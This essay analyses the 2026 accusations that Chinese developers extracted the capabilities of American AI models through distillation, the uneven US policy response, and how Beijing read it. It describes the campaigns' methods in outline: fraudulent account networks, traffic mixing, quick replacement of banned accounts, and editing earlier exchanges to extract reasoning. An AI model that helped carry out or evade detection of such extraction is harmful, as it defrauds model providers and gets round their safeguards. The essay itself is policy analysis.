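In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting the capabilities of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, although American officials have since singled out DeepSeek.

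Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how the campaigns worked. Commercial middlemen ran networks of fake accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the Chinese developers' questions with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to produce scores for training a model, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

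OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to get round its restrictions, and Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign against its model. In a June letter, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

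Nobody knows how much the Chinese developers gained. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. If the three companies had split these equally, each would have received 8 to 21 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. But MiniMax had most of the exchanges, so an equal split overstates the other two companies' shares. Measuring the benefit would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had learned from American models, but CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if their developers had put useful skills first.

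Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvement in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture. The American companies have a commercial interest in saying otherwise. Chinese sources provide better evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

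It is also uncertain whether the Chinese state is involved. CNAS thinks the similar methods of the three campaigns suggest sustained and possibly coordinated efforts, but companies that hire the same kind of middleman would probably also end up with similar methods. If Beijing knew about the campaigns but had no part in them, the United States should infer less about Beijing's aims from them than from a theft Beijing had ordered.

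The two sides may also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. One objection to condemning it is that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, and according to Just Security, any serious discussion has to answer it. A Chinese official who considers distillation fair is more likely to see an ordinary penalty as proof of hostility.

### Two insiders

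Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was involved with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, the crime of stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government.

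The Biden administration charged Ding and the Trump administration tried him, although the two had very different policies towards China. Almost any American government would have prosecuted an engineer caught with such files, so Beijing could learn very little from the case about how the United States would use an AI lead.

The arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that Chinese citizens aren't the only ones who come under suspicion. If he did hide a recording device where executives met, he could have recorded them discussing what they intended to do, which model weights don't contain. But they were company executives, not government officials, and an arrest does not establish guilt.

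### What Washington did, and why it said it acted

The American government was slow to respond to distillation. In 2024 Microsoft's researchers noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. A year later the administration made it easier for Chinese firms to buy some advanced American chips. It began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 to commercial buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

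The table lists the main decisions that followed in 2026. Only two of the six rest mainly on the extraction of AI capabilities.

| Month | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House memorandum on distillation | Extraction of American capabilities |
| June | Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to a list of companies | Alleged links to China's armed forces |
| June | Commerce Department reportedly holds back more than 100 blacklistings | Avoiding friction with Beijing, according to unnamed sources |
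| September | FBI, NSA and CISA advisory | Extraction of American capabilities |
| October | Government publishes an order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Security of government data |
| November | New rule on remote access to chips | Closing a gap in export controls |

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. In a memorandum, he promised to help companies identify such activity and said the administration would explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalty (PBS, 2026). The day before, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Next Web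 pointed out that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Beijing could have taken the memorandum as a change of policy or as an attempt to gain leverage before the talks.

In June Reuters reported that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell goods or software to listed companies, and would probably not get one. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a committee of several departments had approved the additions in 2025, but Commerce hadn't published any additions since that October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, feared escalating tensions with China.

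Washington's decision to put the listings aside was not mainly a decision to overlook distillation. It looks like the kind of restraint that should be informative in theory, since Washington had a reprisal ready and Beijing could learn that it had held back. But the committee had approved the listings before Anthropic made its accusations, and mostly for other reasons. American officials accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to get banned chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Other companies on the list had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones or sold restricted chips to universities.

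Washington also had a strong selfish motive for restraint. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American arms manufacturers and carmakers need, and had already shown that it would restrict exports of them. Even a government that deeply resented distillation might have held back to protect its supply.

Beijing learned of the restraint from a leak. This may have made the news more believable than an official announcement would have been, because at least one of the sources seemed to want the companies listed and had no obvious wish to reassure China. But the leaked account also gave the motive for the restraint, fear of escalation, in its first paragraph.

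The lack of any penalty for distillation itself is also hard to interpret. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover distillation and that Anthropic was asking the government for help. Yet Just Security argues that the Entity List was available, since the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. In July the American and Chinese governments held talks in Chengdu, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation.

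In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA (the American cyber security agency) issued their joint advisory. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) to the three Anthropic had already named, and said that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. An advisory gives companies guidance on protecting themselves and imposes no direct penalty on the accused beyond embarrassment.

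Xi visited Washington the same month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI, but Trump ruled out sharing the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In signalling theory, if an owner could share its technology but openly refuses, its rival has some reason to doubt its restraint. The doubt should be modest here, because a restrained government with a lead of a year or more might also want to keep its lead.

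On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* notes that the department's secretary had signed the order on 24 July, so it can't have been a response to the September advisory, though press reports presented it as the latest step in a crackdown. Its stated reasons are risks to American users, including the storage of their data in China, their prompts passing through Chinese servers, and security flaws. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* adds that the department thought the models themselves might contain malware. A government could have issued the same order for these reasons even if DeepSeek had never queried an American model.

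The most damaging measure came in November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which Washington's export controls did not clearly forbid. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides a Chinese company with computing power above a set limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* includes an estimate that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

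The stated purpose was to stop companies from circumventing existing controls. The immediate trigger seems to have been a scandal over chips and an alleged Chinese spy, over which the head of Nvidia had just lost his job. Distillation was at most a secondary concern. Chinese developers still face barriers to distillation and limits on computing power at the same time. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), from the US government broadcaster VOA, quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, who expects the barriers to distillation to slow updates of existing models and the limits on computing power to delay the next generation. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

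### How Beijing read the restraint and the curbs

One Chinese source described the June restraint favourably. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, said in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) that, if the report was true, it was "a positive signal" that would help to stabilise relations. Global Times is a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, so its editors were presumably willing to let readers see this view. The article's headline attributes the remark to "experts", but the other scholar quoted only criticised American export controls in general.

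Hu was also talking about the state of relations after recent high-level meetings. He told the United States in particular to keep relations from slipping back, but he did not say that it had forgiven distillation or would use an AI lead with restraint. He added that blacklists had done little to slow China and had pushed its companies to develop their own technology. That gives Beijing another reason not to be grateful when the United States withholds such a punishment, because the United States gives up little by withholding one that doesn't work.

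The Chinese government gave Washington no credit. Asked about the same report on 17 June, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposed America's overstretching of national security and abuse of export controls, and urged the United States to stop politicising trade and technology. Eight days earlier he had made much the same complaint about the Pentagon's new list. Responding in October to the order against DeepSeek, the ministry's spokeswoman Mao Ning again objected to the "over-generalization of national security" and the politicisation of trade and technology, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

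Lin was responding to news of American restraint and Mao to a ban, but they said almost the same thing. Signalling theory calls this pooling, and it means an outsider can't use the ministry's replies to tell whether Beijing thought better of the United States in June than in October. The ministry also demanded an end to American sanctions in January 2025, after an earlier Pentagon list and before R1 appeared. Its talk of suppression is therefore poor evidence that the countermeasures of 2026 made Beijing more suspicious.

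Beijing reacted more sharply in November, when the commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule on remote access and threatened countermeasures. The sharper reaction may reflect the harm the rule would do to Chinese developers rather than a new view of American aims.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, an honour he had not previously given any foreign leader. They agreed to draw up a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for joint work to keep AI under human control. The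 two leaders reached no major agreement and left the extension of a trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, to a later meeting.

Analysts in and outside China offered several explanations for why Xi embraced Trump while Trump's administration was tightening its controls. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the administration and wanted to preserve their relationship with Trump. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing saw Trump as a check on people who wanted a harder line. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that the Chinese regarded such "noises" as a natural part of the relationship.

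On this evidence, Beijing didn't take the curbs as proof that Trump was hostile, as a thief that mistook every countermeasure for hostility would have. But Beijing did not trust the United States either. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, warned that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China and that his country should not "harbour excessive illusions". Dan Wang, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, counted the easing of the technology embargo among the things China had "secured" from a United States that had gained nothing in return. Wang does not speak for Beijing, but if officials there agree with her, they regard American restraint as something China won through its own leverage rather than as a sign of American goodwill.

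These remarks were made in public, some of them by people who depend on the Chinese authorities' tolerance. Xi's advisers may tell him something quite different in private.

### Agencies and companies at cross purposes

Signalling theory usually treats a state as one actor with one set of intentions. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list, and in the same month it emerged that the Commerce Department was holding back more than 100 other listings. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the bureaucracy had reached its conclusion but the political leadership had declined to ratify it. A Chinese analyst could treat either decision as the true American position, depending on what he already believed.

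The disagreement became almost official in November, when the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access but announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, takes this as a sign of how divided the government was. Bessent had complained days earlier about delays at Commerce. On the day of the announcement, reporters asked Trump about the divisions, and he replied that you wouldn't want to insult China just before you got there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

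Such divisions can make an owner's restraint much less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose, as in the earlier example of retaliation, that a restrained owner would punish a theft with probability 0.7 and a domineering one with probability 0.9. If the owner holds back, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3, and the rival's belief in its restraint rises from 0.31 to 0.57. Now suppose there is an even chance that the decision lay with officials who would have held back with probability 0.2 whatever the president wanted. The probabilities of holding back become 0.25 and 0.15, and the belief rises only to 0.43. If fear of losing rare earths would have made a domineering president as likely to hold back as a restrained one, with probability 0.3, the belief stays at 0.31.

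Elections add to the uncertainty. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and several analysts expected them to press for stricter controls on chips. Trump has only two years left in office. Even if Beijing were certain that he wished it well, it could not be sure that his successor would, and AI models may be much more powerful by then.

American companies have meanwhile taken their own measures. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic and has tightened its identity checks. In October it also stopped users from editing the record of earlier exchanges, a practice that had made the model's reasoning easier to extract. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Companies would take these measures to protect their business under any president.

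Some of the same industry's behaviour looks like tolerance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out access to leading American models through their cloud services, and CNAS notes that they also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Amazon promises customers that it won't show their prompts to the models' developers, so Anthropic may be unable to see distillation on Amazon's service. A Chinese developer that finds this route open shouldn't conclude that anyone in Washington wanted it open. In the April memorandum, the government promises to share intelligence with developers, which makes company decisions even harder to interpret. When Anthropic closes an account, its Chinese user can't tell whether Anthropic noticed the activity itself or a government agency tipped it off.

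### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional account published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a much clearer sequence of events. In early 2027, Chinese agents copy the weights of the leading American AI company's best model. A monitoring system detects the transfer immediately, the company tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The president orders cyberattacks on China's leading developer, but they do little damage because China has concentrated its computers in a well-protected site. Military and intelligence staff join the American company's security team, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

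This scenario is conjecture, not evidence of how governments behave. It fits the expectation that theft leads to retaliation, more secrecy and a faster race, but it leaves out most of what made the events of 2026 hard to interpret. In the scenario, the victim knows at once what it has lost and to whom, and the president answers on behalf of the whole country. In 2026, companies made the accusations, the culprits were also companies, and the American government took over a year to respond and then contradicted itself.

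A real theft of weights might fall somewhere in between. It would be harder to excuse than distillation, since nobody could call it heavy use of a public service, and a president would face more pressure to act once someone discovered it.
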